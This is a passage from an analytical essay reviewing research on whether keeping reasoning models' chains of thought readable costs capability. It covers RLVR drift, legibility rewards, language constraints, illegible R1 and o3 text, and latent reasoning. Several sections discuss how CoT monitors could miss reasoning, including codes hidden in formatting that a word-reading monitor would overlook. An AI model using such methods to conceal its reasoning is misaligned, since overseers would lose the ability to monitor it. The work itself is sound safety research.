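The argument about hard tasks remains partly convincing, because a model that solves problems beyond human ability must write things that people rarely or never write. But unfamiliar text can still be readable, as new proofs usually are to mathematicians. It is an open question whether models will need concepts that people can't learn from reading the CoT, and the theorem doesn't help to settle it.

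Sullivan and Koller also concede that they don't know how steeply the best achievable reward rises with drift, so very little drift may be enough for any practical purpose on some tasks. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't test the third theorem, though they plan to add a test in a later version.

### What happened in small models

Sullivan and Koller's experiments do address when drift occurs. The researchers expected it mainly on tasks the model could not already do, because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model. The model has to discover new behaviour for such tasks and may pick up new wording as it does. On a familiar task, they expected RLVR only to make existing good behaviour more frequent.

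The experiment used three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which had been pretrained on text but not trained further. Each model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions, using RLVR and, separately, SFT on those solutions. Each pairing of model and method was run with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

To estimate legibility, they cut off each CoT at 10% intervals, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Plotting the readers' success rate at each cut-off gives a curve for each training method, and the area between the two curves summarises the difference. A negative number means the CoTs were harder to follow after RLVR.

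| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, versions with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The accuracy before training includes cases where the model answered correctly but then went on to invent more questions. The trained models got no credit for such responses, since the checker looked only at the last answer. Qwen could already do most of the sums, and about two-thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their CoTs became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller predicted this pattern, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three models that differ in many other ways. The task was familiar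 only to Qwen.

The legibility test gives a low score to a CoT that leaves the decisive sum until the last line, even if the CoT is easy to read, because the readers never see that line. The SFT models also imitated the dataset's solutions, which work through each problem in a regular order. Some of the difference may therefore come from how early the CoT reveals the answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their small models became as illegible as some frontier models have.

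Sullivan and Koller also replaced the three readers with models that had gone through the same training as the writer, starting from a different random seed. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were still harder for these readers to follow than those trained with SFT, by 0.17 and 0.09, while Qwen's were again easier, by 0.56. Each Llama and Gemma run seems to have drifted in its own direction. If that holds for large models, a monitor won't necessarily understand a CoT just because it had the same training as the model that wrote it.

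Llama and Gemma, the two models whose CoTs drifted under RLVR, scored nine and twelve points higher in accuracy when trained on readable solutions instead, and their CoTs were easier to follow. This doesn't show a general alignment surplus, because the SFT models had worked solutions to copy, while the RLVR models had to find their own. Developers working on problems at the edge of a model's ability usually have few such solutions, which is why they turn to RLVR. Still, the lower RLVR scores mean that the drift here wasn't a sign of better reasoning. Measuring the alignment tax would require running RLVR twice on the same problems, once with something that keeps the CoT readable and once without it.

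### What a reward for readability costs

A study of two larger models comes closer to that comparison. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could continue. The model being trained, called the speaker, writes a CoT and an answer. The researchers cut the CoT at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give each fragment to three listener models, which continue the reasoning to an answer. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

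The team trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, each with about 14 billion parameters, on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other sets of puzzles and logic problems. For Qwen3 they also had a language model grade the legibility of the CoTs with the prompt that Emmons and colleagues had written. These are the averages over the four test sets:

| What training aimed at | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Phi-4 | Legibility, Qwen3-14B |
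|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Both, in a single reward | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| Agreement by reinforcement learning, correct answers by SFT (REMUL) | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Training for correct answers alone made the CoTs slightly less legible, as expected from the account of RLVR above. Training for agreement alone made them more legible but lowered accuracy by two to three points compared with no training. This loss is unsurprising, because a speaker could earn the full reward by leading every listener to the same wrong answer.

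REMUL, the method the team recommends, keeps the listener reward but adds a separate round of SFT that trains the model only on the tokens of the correct answer, not the CoT. Whether the result counts as a tax depends on the baseline. REMUL improves both accuracy and legibility over the original model. But a developer would more likely compare it with training for correct answers alone. Against that baseline, it loses about 1 point of accuracy on Qwen3 and 1.5 on Phi-4, and gains about 3 points of legibility on Qwen3.

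Even this small loss is uncertain. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, so a single question moves its score by 0.8 points. The largest set, with 3,259 logic puzzles, gives the most reliable comparison. On it, REMUL scored 35.7% with Qwen3 and 30.6% with Phi-4, while the comparison model scored 38.3% and 32.3%. Part of that gap may come from something other than the reward for readability, because REMUL teaches correct answers through supervised fine-tuning and the comparison model learned them through reinforcement learning.

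The poor result of the single combined reward also seems partly due to how the reward was weighted. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that the two goals interfered with each other, with agreement rising during training while correctness stayed flat. They describe the goals as equally weighted, but in their formula agreement can earn up to nine points and a correct answer only three. If they implemented the formula as written, a speaker gained far more by persuading its listeners than by being right, and a different weighting might have done better.

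The choice of training questions mattered more than any of this. When the team used REMUL with training questions from FOLIO, one of the four test sets, accuracy on that set's test questions rose from 77.3% to 83.0%. But among answers changed by a hint in the prompt, the share that disclosed the hint's influence fell from 64.6% to 61.3%. Better training data could therefore raise accuracy by more than the listener reward lowers it, but might also undo part of the reward's improvement in faithfulness.

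REMUL also shows that reasoning can get shorter without becoming cryptic. Qwen3's outputs became 1% to 8% shorter on three of the four test sets and about 3% longer on the fourth, and the model used fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" that signal a change of course. The shorter outputs came at least partly from fewer detours, which readers would want removed.

A loss of 1 to 1.5 points would make a surplus easier to reach than the three-point loss assumed earlier. In that example, an unreadable model completes 70% of its tasks and its users repair 10% of the failures. A readable model that completes 68.5% to 69% would break even if its users repaired 13% to 14% of its failures, compared with 18% for a three-point loss. But these are small research models, and 1,250 training questions are very few compared with the number used to train a frontier model. The loss from keeping a CoT readable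 over a much longer run could be larger.

### Holding a model to one language

The best-known report of a readability tax comes from DeepSeek, whose model DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced CoTs that were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, the developers then added a language-based penalty, which made the CoT more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller give no figure for the loss and treat it as support for their third theorem. They also doubt whether mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it all the time. A reader who knows both languages or a monitor built on a multilingual model could follow a mixed CoT. The penalty requires a model to stick to one language, which is narrower than requiring it to be readable.

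Forbidding a model to switch languages in its CoT may well lower its performance. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B work through school maths problems in English and again in other languages. On roughly 3% to 9% of all problems, depending on the language, the other CoT reached the right answer and the English one didn't. A second attempt in English would also have solved some of these, so the figures overstate the benefit of switching. Ye and colleagues then trained models to pick a suitable language for each question. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 76.6% to 77.7% on the maths problems, and from 73.7% to 78.1% on questions about food customs around the world. The larger Qwen3-32B gained less than one point on both. A rule against switching would forgo gains of about this size, but a developer with a multilingual monitor doesn't need the rule, because all of these CoTs are in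 human languages.

Many models reason in English whatever language the question is in, so their CoT is no use to somebody who reads only Greek or Hindi. Making a model reason in the user's language makes the CoT readable to that user, and the resulting loss in capability can be measured. But part of that loss may come from the model having seen less text in that language, rather than from the requirement to reason readably.

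In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning in the user's language affects a model's performance on moral dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Each dilemma comes with a description of a person's values, and the model has to decide whether that person would find an action acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous. The researchers forced Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language by writing the first word of its reasoning for it, such as "Primero" for Spanish. Its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to each of the three verdicts, fell by 2.17 points on average.

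They then trained the model on its own successful reasoning about similar dilemmas in all six languages. After that, it mostly reasoned in the user's language without being forced to, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model did when its reasoning language wasn't forced. Forcing the first word as well increased the lead to 2.02 points. In Hindi, however, the original unforced model still scored highest.

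Lee and colleagues show that the performance drop from switching an untrained model into another language is a poor guide to the effect of switching after training, because much of the drop reflects lack of practice. Their results don't establish their stronger conclusion, that training breaks the trade-off between legibility and performance. Their trained model had practised on moral dilemmas and received a prompt listing relevant ethical principles, so its gain doesn't separate the effect of language from that of practice. They also report no comparison with a trained model that reasons in English about questions in the other languages, and such a model might have gained even more.

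Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Building Multilingual Bridges* and dispute that a "multilinguality tax" is inevitable. They trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on a mixture of English reasoning, translated reasoning in 44 other languages and ordinary instructions without reasoning. It reasons in the language of the question more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, with what they describe as minimal loss of performance. They attribute the tax to building an English reasoner first and adapting it later. The mixture still needed plenty of English reasoning, especially for difficult maths, so the model seems to use skill it acquires in English when it reasons in other languages.

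### How a loss can come from the recipe

A study of reasoning in Greek shows how easily other faults can be mistaken for a readability tax. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) started from several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Before training, none of 1,000 CoTs written for Greek questions was predominantly in Greek. After SFT on Greek and English examples, about 98% were, and the model still reasoned in English for English questions.

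On 5,156 Greek questions in maths, commonsense and logic, the Qwen model trained to reason in Greek scored 73.7% and the original 80.6%. This 6.9-point drop is far larger than the one from REMUL's listener reward, but it may partly reflect chance, because the trained model's score comes from a single training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already found that scores vary widely between runs. When they trained an earlier version three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate that detecting a real difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, which they couldn't afford.

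Much of the loss also disappears on a closer look at the answers. Every prompt asked the model to end with a particular line, and on 24% of questions the trained model didn't. The scorer then had to hunt for an answer elsewhere in the text and often found none, or the wrong one. Counting only the responses that included the line, the gaps are smaller:

| Subject | Gap to the original model, all responses | Gap, responses with the requested line |
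|---|---|---|
| Maths | 9.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Commonsense | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Logic | 5.3 points | 3.2 points |

These smaller gaps may understate the real difference, because a model could be more likely to omit the line on questions it finds hard. Still, the maths result is hard to explain if reasoning in Greek was the main problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace the missing lines mostly to the half of their training data made up of ordinary conversations without reasoning. Across 15 trained versions of the Qwen model, those that skipped this half averaged 73.6% on a 1,000-question test, while those trained on it after learning to reason averaged 66.7%. The versions also differed in other ways in their data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But both groups reasoned in Greek, and the choice of training recipe changed their scores by as much as Greek reasoning had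 appeared to.

The best of those 15 versions scored 76.5% on that test, 0.7 points below the original model's 77.2%. The 6.9-point loss came from a different model and a different test, and picking the best of 15 versions makes this result look better than a typical one. Still, it shows that a model can reason in Greek almost as accurately as the original does in its usual mixture of English and Greek.

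In the most direct test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied only the language of the CoT, keeping the questions and the answer language the same. Scores with Greek and English reasoning differed by 1.4 points, which was well within chance. An earlier comparison had put Greek reasoning 17.5 points behind English, but they found that its English questions were easier.

Some models still use more computing to reason in a readable language, depending on how wordy the original model was. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, because the models' vocabularies suit English better. After the same kind of training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used about 1.6 times as many tokens for a typical Greek CoT as the original model had used. The Qwen model used only a third as many as before, because its training examples had taught it to reason far more briefly.

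Kirouane and Petrocheilos also applied reinforcement learning to the trained Qwen model, which cut the share of answers without the requested line from 24% to 2.5%. The model still reasoned in Greek in 98.2% of CoTs, although the reward was for accuracy alone. Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model also had little new to learn and kept its CoTs legible. On tasks that a model can already mostly do, a developer may be able to teach readable reasoning once and keep it without training for it again. Readability is harder to keep in a long training run on problems the model can't yet solve, where Llama and Gemma drifted away from legible reasoning.

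## Whether unreadable passages make models more capable

Large reasoning models sometimes write passages much stranger than the small models' abbreviated sums. While working out how many products a reaction of bromobenzene can give, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" in its CoT, and shortly afterwards it settled on two. Removing such passages will reduce capability if they help a model reach its answers, but should reduce it very little if they are a by-product of training.

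### What the strange text might be doing

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) considers three explanations for unreadable passages. They may be a training artefact, if unstable reinforcement learning damaged the model so that it occasionally produces random words. They may be useful compression, which packs more reasoning into each token than English can or uses concepts that English has no words for. Or they may be vestigial, because RLVR rewarded nonsense words along with the good steps they happened to follow.

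Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the idea of vestigial reasoning, meant text that is of no use to the trained model. Jose uses the term for text that contains no reasoning but still cues the model to take its next step. A developer could delete the kind of text Biddulph describes without losing anything, but would have to train the model to continue without the cue before deleting the kind Jose describes.

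1a3orn (2025) also suggests, in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, that nonsense might help a model stop reasoning in circles by pushing the circular reasoning further back in its context. In one CoT, OpenAI's o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", told itself to step back, and then returned to the decision it had to make. Even if the nonsense helped there, a readable change of subject might have worked as well. 1a3orn proposes removing the strange words to distinguish between the explanations. Performance should fall a great deal if the words belong to a more efficient language, and slightly or not at all if they are accidental.

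### Cutting the illegible part out

Jose tried a version of this test. He gave 14 models very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. A language model graded each CoT in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving clear text a 1 and less legible text higher scores. Jose considers text that scores above 5 hard to monitor.

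Every reasoning model Jose tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible CoTs and then returned to clear prose for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributes the illegibility to reinforcement learning. CoTs also tended to become less legible as they went on, and on harder questions.

He then cut QwQ's CoTs at the point where chunks began to score 6 or more, and made the model answer immediately from what was left. His post reports a 36% rise in incorrect answers, while his paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy. These figures are consistent if both are relative changes and QwQ originally got about 40% of the questions right. Accuracy would then fall from 40% to 19%, and the share of wrong answers, counting partly correct ones as wrong, would rise from 60% to 81%, or by about 35%. A starting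 score of 40% is plausible, since R1 scored about that on similar questions.

Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model. To test whether it was more useful than ordinary language, he had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether more legible attempts were more often correct. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of r = 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness. Jose took this as evidence against the idea that illegible text is a useful compression of the model's reasoning, and he expects training models to reason legibly wouldn't reduce their performance much.

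The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because illegible text did not appear at random across QwQ's attempts. If QwQ produces it mostly when an attempt is already going badly, the text could help and still show no advantage on average. It could also do harm that the average hides, if QwQ produces it mostly when an attempt is going well.

### Why truncation overstates the loss

The truncation result seems to suggest a large alignment tax, but it measures something else. Let A be the accuracy of a model that reasons however it likes, A_leg its accuracy after training that keeps the CoT legible, and A_cut its accuracy when it has to answer from the legible beginning of its usual CoT. Then

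$$\text{benchmark loss} = A - A_{\text{leg}}, \qquad \text{truncation effect} = A - A_{\text{cut}}$$

With the starting score assumed above, the truncation effect is about 21 points. Readers of Jose's post gave two reasons why A_cut would be low even if the illegible words had no effect.

Truncation removes everything after the cut, including useful steps. One reader imagined a model that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12, correctly getting 72, then 158, then 170, but scatters the word "marinade" among the later sums. Cutting the CoT at the first "marinade" leaves the model with only 72, so it will probably get the answer wrong, even though the word contributed nothing. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks, to discard less of the legible text near the cut, and got similar results. Cutting in smaller chunks still removes the useful steps that come later.

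The same reader suggested having a language model strike out only the nonsense words and expected little loss. Jose doubted that a language model could tell which words to strike. One garbled passage in his data contained the phrase "three product calculation", and the correct answer was three. A Claude model of the time failed to explain the passage when he asked it to.

Deleting text also puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training. Biddulph gave the example of a model that decided loan applications with a bias it had learned in training. When he had it answer without writing its usual reasoning, its score fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. He thinks the reasoning had contained nothing the model needed and that removing it merely confused the model. Fabien Roger, who had run a related experiment at Anthropic, made the same objection to Jose's test. He accepted that illegible text may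 help a model by keeping its context familiar, but he didn't think that should count as useful.

Roger proposed deleting the illegible text and then retraining a model on the edited CoTs, so that it could get used to reasoning without that text. He predicted with 90% confidence that none of the models Jose studied would lose more than 3%, and thought more careful deletion could bring the loss below 1%. If these are points of accuracy, 3% is the loss assumed in the earlier break-even example. Jose guessed that models whose CoTs were at least as illegible as o3's would lose more than 3%, but less than they lost from truncation. Both could be right, because about half of the CoTs from R1 and QwQ were already fairly legible. Jose had planned a retraining experiment but never ran it.

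### Retraining on paraphrased reasoning

Roger's earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested whether readable CoTs contain hidden reasoning. A model could in principle store information in the form of its text and read it back later. For instance, it could use a numbered list for one intermediate result and a bulleted list for another. A monitor that read only the words would miss this.

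Roger took 10,000 CoTs in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly answered maths problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standard style. He trained one copy of 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the model had relied on a code in the formatting or wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. On 1,500 attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies scored almost the same.

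In the discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger turned this into a rough upper bound. Suppose that paraphrasing destroys a share s of any code and that accuracy falls by g points as a result. If the damage is proportional, the whole code contributed

$$\frac{g}{s}$$

points. He thought that the paraphrases had broken at least 20% of any code, which makes the bound five times the measured gap, or about 7 points. The gap was therefore about 1.4 points. Having a CoT at all raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so a code could account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. A gap of 5 points in some future model would worry him much more, because the same calculation would put the contribution of hidden reasoning at up to 25 points.

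The bound depends on the guess that s is at least 20%. One commenter noted that a consistent paraphraser could preserve a code by translating it. If it always swapped numbered and bulleted lists, for example, the new model could learn the reversed code just as easily. Roger replied that the paraphrases looked standardised and partly random, which would break such links. When he had the CoTs paraphrased in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, the results were slightly worse. This could mean that more of a code was lost, or only that the text was harder to imitate.

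Models also did much worse when trained on CoTs, original or paraphrased, with 20% of the words removed. Models trained with an empty CoT, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, performed poorly too. So the words of the reasoning mattered, and extra tokens alone couldn't replace them, although Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that later models can make some use of such tokens.

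Roger's design avoids the main fault of truncation because each copy learns the kind of CoT it will later have to write. He had also tried interfering with the finished model's CoT as it worked, but just asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its MATH accuracy by 7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was already readable, however, so the main result doesn't show how much capability a model loses when training removes gibberish.

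### A fault at the hosting company

Part of the gibberish in Jose's study turned out to have a simpler cause. R1 is an open model, so any company with enough hardware can host it. Jose used it through OpenRouter, a service that passed his requests to one such company, Targon. nostalgebraist, who also wrote the comment about an alignment surplus, had used R1 a lot and found its CoTs fluent even on long, hard problems. He knew that a badly configured server can make R1 produce what he calls "token soup" in both its answers and its CoTs, and he suspected that this had happened in Jose's study.

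*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita. It used the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each, and the same grader, GPT-4o.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the CoTs from Novita scored above 5. At Targon, 60 scored 7 or more, and 42 of those ended in a wrong answer. With about 300 answers from each host, the 3.9-point difference in correct answers could easily be chance. The 11.5-point drop in incorrect answers is about three times its standard error, assuming the answers are independent, so it is unlikely to be chance.

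nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's CoTs had averaged 7 or more. There 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. This comparison flatters Novita somewhat, because he selected the questions where Targon's reasoning had been worst, and even a second run at Targon would probably have gone better on them. Both hosts seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so a difference in precision doesn't explain the result.

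Jose found the re-run convincing. He conceded that faulty hosting had contaminated his results, that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and that he should have checked beforehand which hosts were serving the model properly. He still thinks his results on how models use illegible text are interesting, and that the Qwen results are probably less sensitive to the choice of host, although he isn't confident of that. He also argued that the re-run doesn't show that illegible text is useless, since such text could help a model, but less than legible reasoning would. nostalgebraist agreed, and said he had meant only that illegible text was no better than legible reasoning.

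The alignment tax depends on how illegible reasoning compares with legible reasoning, because a developer who wants a readable model can train it to write legibly instead of cutting off its reasoning at the first strange word. R1 shows no sign of a tax, since it did at least as well when its CoTs were readable. But nostalgebraist didn't re-run R1-Zero, so the re-run can't show what DeepSeek gave up to make R1 more readable than that model.

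### How reliable the illegibility scores are

Jose's remaining results depend on a language model's judgement of what is illegible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a note from April 2026, describes difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and in detecting it with language models. Its author explained in a comment on Jose's post that graders gave different scores and may have been reacting to Chinese words even where the words made sense. Some of the complaints about the Novita CoTs have a similar problem. GPT-4o marked one down partly for chemical notation that might confuse readers who don't know it, but that difficulty comes more from the chemistry than from the model's writing.

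This weakens the finding that CoTs become less legible on harder questions, because the grader may have found those questions harder to follow. It is a smaller problem for the near-zero correlation. Random grading errors pull a correlation towards zero, but even if only a quarter of the variation in the scores reflected real differences in legibility, the standard correction would only double r, to about 0.12. A systematic error, such as mistaking Chinese for gibberish, could distort the correlation in either direction.

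The April note also reports an experiment in which QwQ received complete CoTs of varying legibility and answered several times from each. Less legible CoTs led to more correct answers, as one would expect if strange text were useful. The advantage disappeared after controlling for length, so the benefit seems to have come from the length of the reasoning rather than its strangeness.

### Trying to produce useful gibberish

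If illegible reasoning were more efficient than English, the right training might produce it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from January 2026, tried to induce such reasoning in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters distilled from R1. The researchers trained the models on maths problems and varied the pressures that might push them away from English.

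The most effective method was a high sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. With a temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for unpredictable text, some models kept or improved their accuracy while writing more and more nonsense. In one example, a model had to work out how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. Its CoT included scraps of Korean, Thai and computer code, but it also subtracted 240 from 800 in plain English, divided 560 by 80 and got 7. The researchers saw this pattern in nearly all the examples and concluded that the models had learned to ignore their own gibberish.

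In another experiment, models earned a reward for moving away from their original way of writing. At ordinary or high temperatures, they often solved the problem legibly and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which earned the reward without disturbing the reasoning.

Limits on length seemed more likely to produce useful compression, and the project tested several. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model had a target of 10 tokens on some problems and 500 on others. It still used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of the others. In a longer run with a target of 50, it mostly stopped calculating and concentrated on hitting the target. Given a 200-metre race that A runs in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, it stated twice that A wins by 14 metres, when the correct answer is 56. When the researchers tightened the target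 gradually, the model got down to about 180 tokens, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Its reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent. The researchers found no good example of compressed reasoning that was both unreadable and effective.

These are small models, and the researchers judged the gibberish to be useless by reading it. They agree that Roger's test would be more rigorous. One reader expected that models trained for longer would start to use the gibberish in context because it was there, and these runs don't rule that out. Another reader had trained a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events. Its CoTs were getting shorter, so he penalised it for straying from a target length. The CoTs stayed normal with a target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, but became strange at 1,000 and complete gibberish at 1,600. He had lost the logs, so this is only an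 anecdote, but it suggests that a model can produce gibberish as padding when it has to write more than the task needs.

A much larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, provides further evidence against the compression explanation. DeepSeek penalized V3.2 for length during training, and the model's CoTs become terser as they go on, with missing verbs and abbreviated names. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a LessWrong post, checks whether the abbreviations save tokens. In a puzzle about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", though each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage of V3.2's shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

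The post concludes that V3.2 is imitating people's hurried notes. The Chinese that occasionally appears in such CoTs supports this, because it sometimes contains a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by pronunciation on a Latin keyboard. Models don't type, so V3.2 must have learned the mistake from human text. A commenter noted, however, that text of human origin can still be very hard to follow. Shorthand that saves no tokens gives the model little advantage over full words.

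### The case of o3

o3's CoTs keep returning to a few odd words, such as "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", sometimes in long repetitions. Poor third-party hosting can't explain this, because OpenAI runs the model itself. In a paper, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured how often the words occur. According to comments on the post *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text, and the odd words were more common on GPQA science questions than in tests for scheming. The post's author had suspected that the published examples were rare and picked for their strangeness, but withdrew the objection when shown these figures.

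Some of o3's words have a use. It writes "watchers" for the people who might be reading its reasoning, so a monitor that knows the word can flag it. The repetitions are less clearly useful as reasoning. One of the paper's authors reports that they came almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the training that made o3 capable. If that is right, the repetitions can't be the source of o3's skill. But the same author says that o3's language had drifted before the safety training, with new terms appearing and old ones changing their meaning. The author expects reinforcement learning on outcomes to cause such drift unless a developer acts against it. This earlier drift might still be useful to o3, even though the repetitions look like a by-product.

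In the same discussion, nostalgebraist accepts that the repetitions do nothing useful. He regards o3 as an exception, even before its safety training. He finds its CoTs far less legible than those of any other family of models he has used, including some more capable than o3, and infers that illegibility has little to do with capability. The paper's author objects that the other developers may have trained their CoTs to be readable, directly or by accident. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic supervised the reasoning of its models before Claude 4.5, then started later models on text from the earlier ones. Jose had also used the Claude models as evidence that legibility sacrifices little capability. They are evidence that a leading model can be legible, but it remains unknown how much more capable they might have been without that supervision.

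nostalgebraist replies that if hidden countermeasures can explain every readable model, no observation of readable models could ever count against the drift theory. The complaint is fair, but it applies to his own inference as well, since neither side knows how the companies trained these models. The comparison between companies gives some evidence that legibility doesn't require a large sacrifice, and very little evidence about a small one.

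OpenAI's next models didn't settle the dispute either. The published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble o3's reasoning and use some of the same words. Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words usually made sense in context, but they became more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suggests that OpenAI may have begun the later models' training with o3's CoTs, which passed on its habits. In that case the vocabulary would persist from model to model without making any of them more capable.

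Roger's method could show whether o3's unusual vocabulary improves its performance. OpenAI would train one copy of a base model on o3's CoTs unchanged and another on the same CoTs with the unusual words deleted or translated into plain English, then compare the two models' scores. Outside researchers can't do this for o3, because OpenAI has published only a small number of its CoTs.

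## What models would gain by reasoning without words

o3 still reasons in text, however strange its vocabulary is. nostalgebraist claimed that readable models have a surplus over a rival that reasons in internal vectors, which holds only if the rival gains little by giving up words. In the earlier example, the unreadable model completed 70% of its tasks alone, three points more than the readable model, and users of the readable model had to repair about 18% of its failures to break even. If the unreadable model completed 80% alone, they would have to repair about 45%.

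### From one token to the next

A transformer converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and passes it up through the layers. The top layer produces another vector, the hidden state, which an output layer converts into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, looks up that token's vector and feeds it into the bottom layer as the next input. Suppose the hidden state represents 408 as the likely result of a multiplication and 398 as a possible alternative. If the model writes "408", the bottom layer receives only the vector for "408", which doesn't record that 398 was a possible alternative.

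A latent-reasoning model skips the choice of a token and feeds the hidden state back instead. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), each step is

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here E(x) is the question converted into vectors, F_θ is the transformer, and e_1 to e_t are the vectors it has fed back so far. The hidden state at the last position is h_t. The function g either leaves it unchanged or applies a small learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. As *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out, this design removes the readable text along with the vocabulary bottleneck.

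### What the extra capacity is worth

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 65,536 bits, so a written CoT would need nearly 4,000 tokens to match one vector. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) expect models to develop reasoning that needs no CoT, partly because a token holds so little compared with the vectors behind it.

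Both figures are upper limits. If a model gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, its choice carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Each number in the vector is stored in 16 bits, but changing the last bit would usually make no difference to what the model does next. A bit helps only if the model has learned to set it at one step and read it at a later one. Even one usable bit per number would give the vector 4,096 bits, the maximum for about 247 tokens. That capacity could be valuable on a task that needs to pass on many quantities at once, but carrying a 1 in an addition needs only one bit.

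The comparison also leaves out much of what an ordinary transformer carries forward from earlier tokens. For each token, the model stores vectors from every layer in a key-value cache and uses them when processing later tokens. Layer 20 can therefore use what layer 19 computed several tokens earlier, whichever token the model chose. The token is a bottleneck only for results that have to return to a lower layer.

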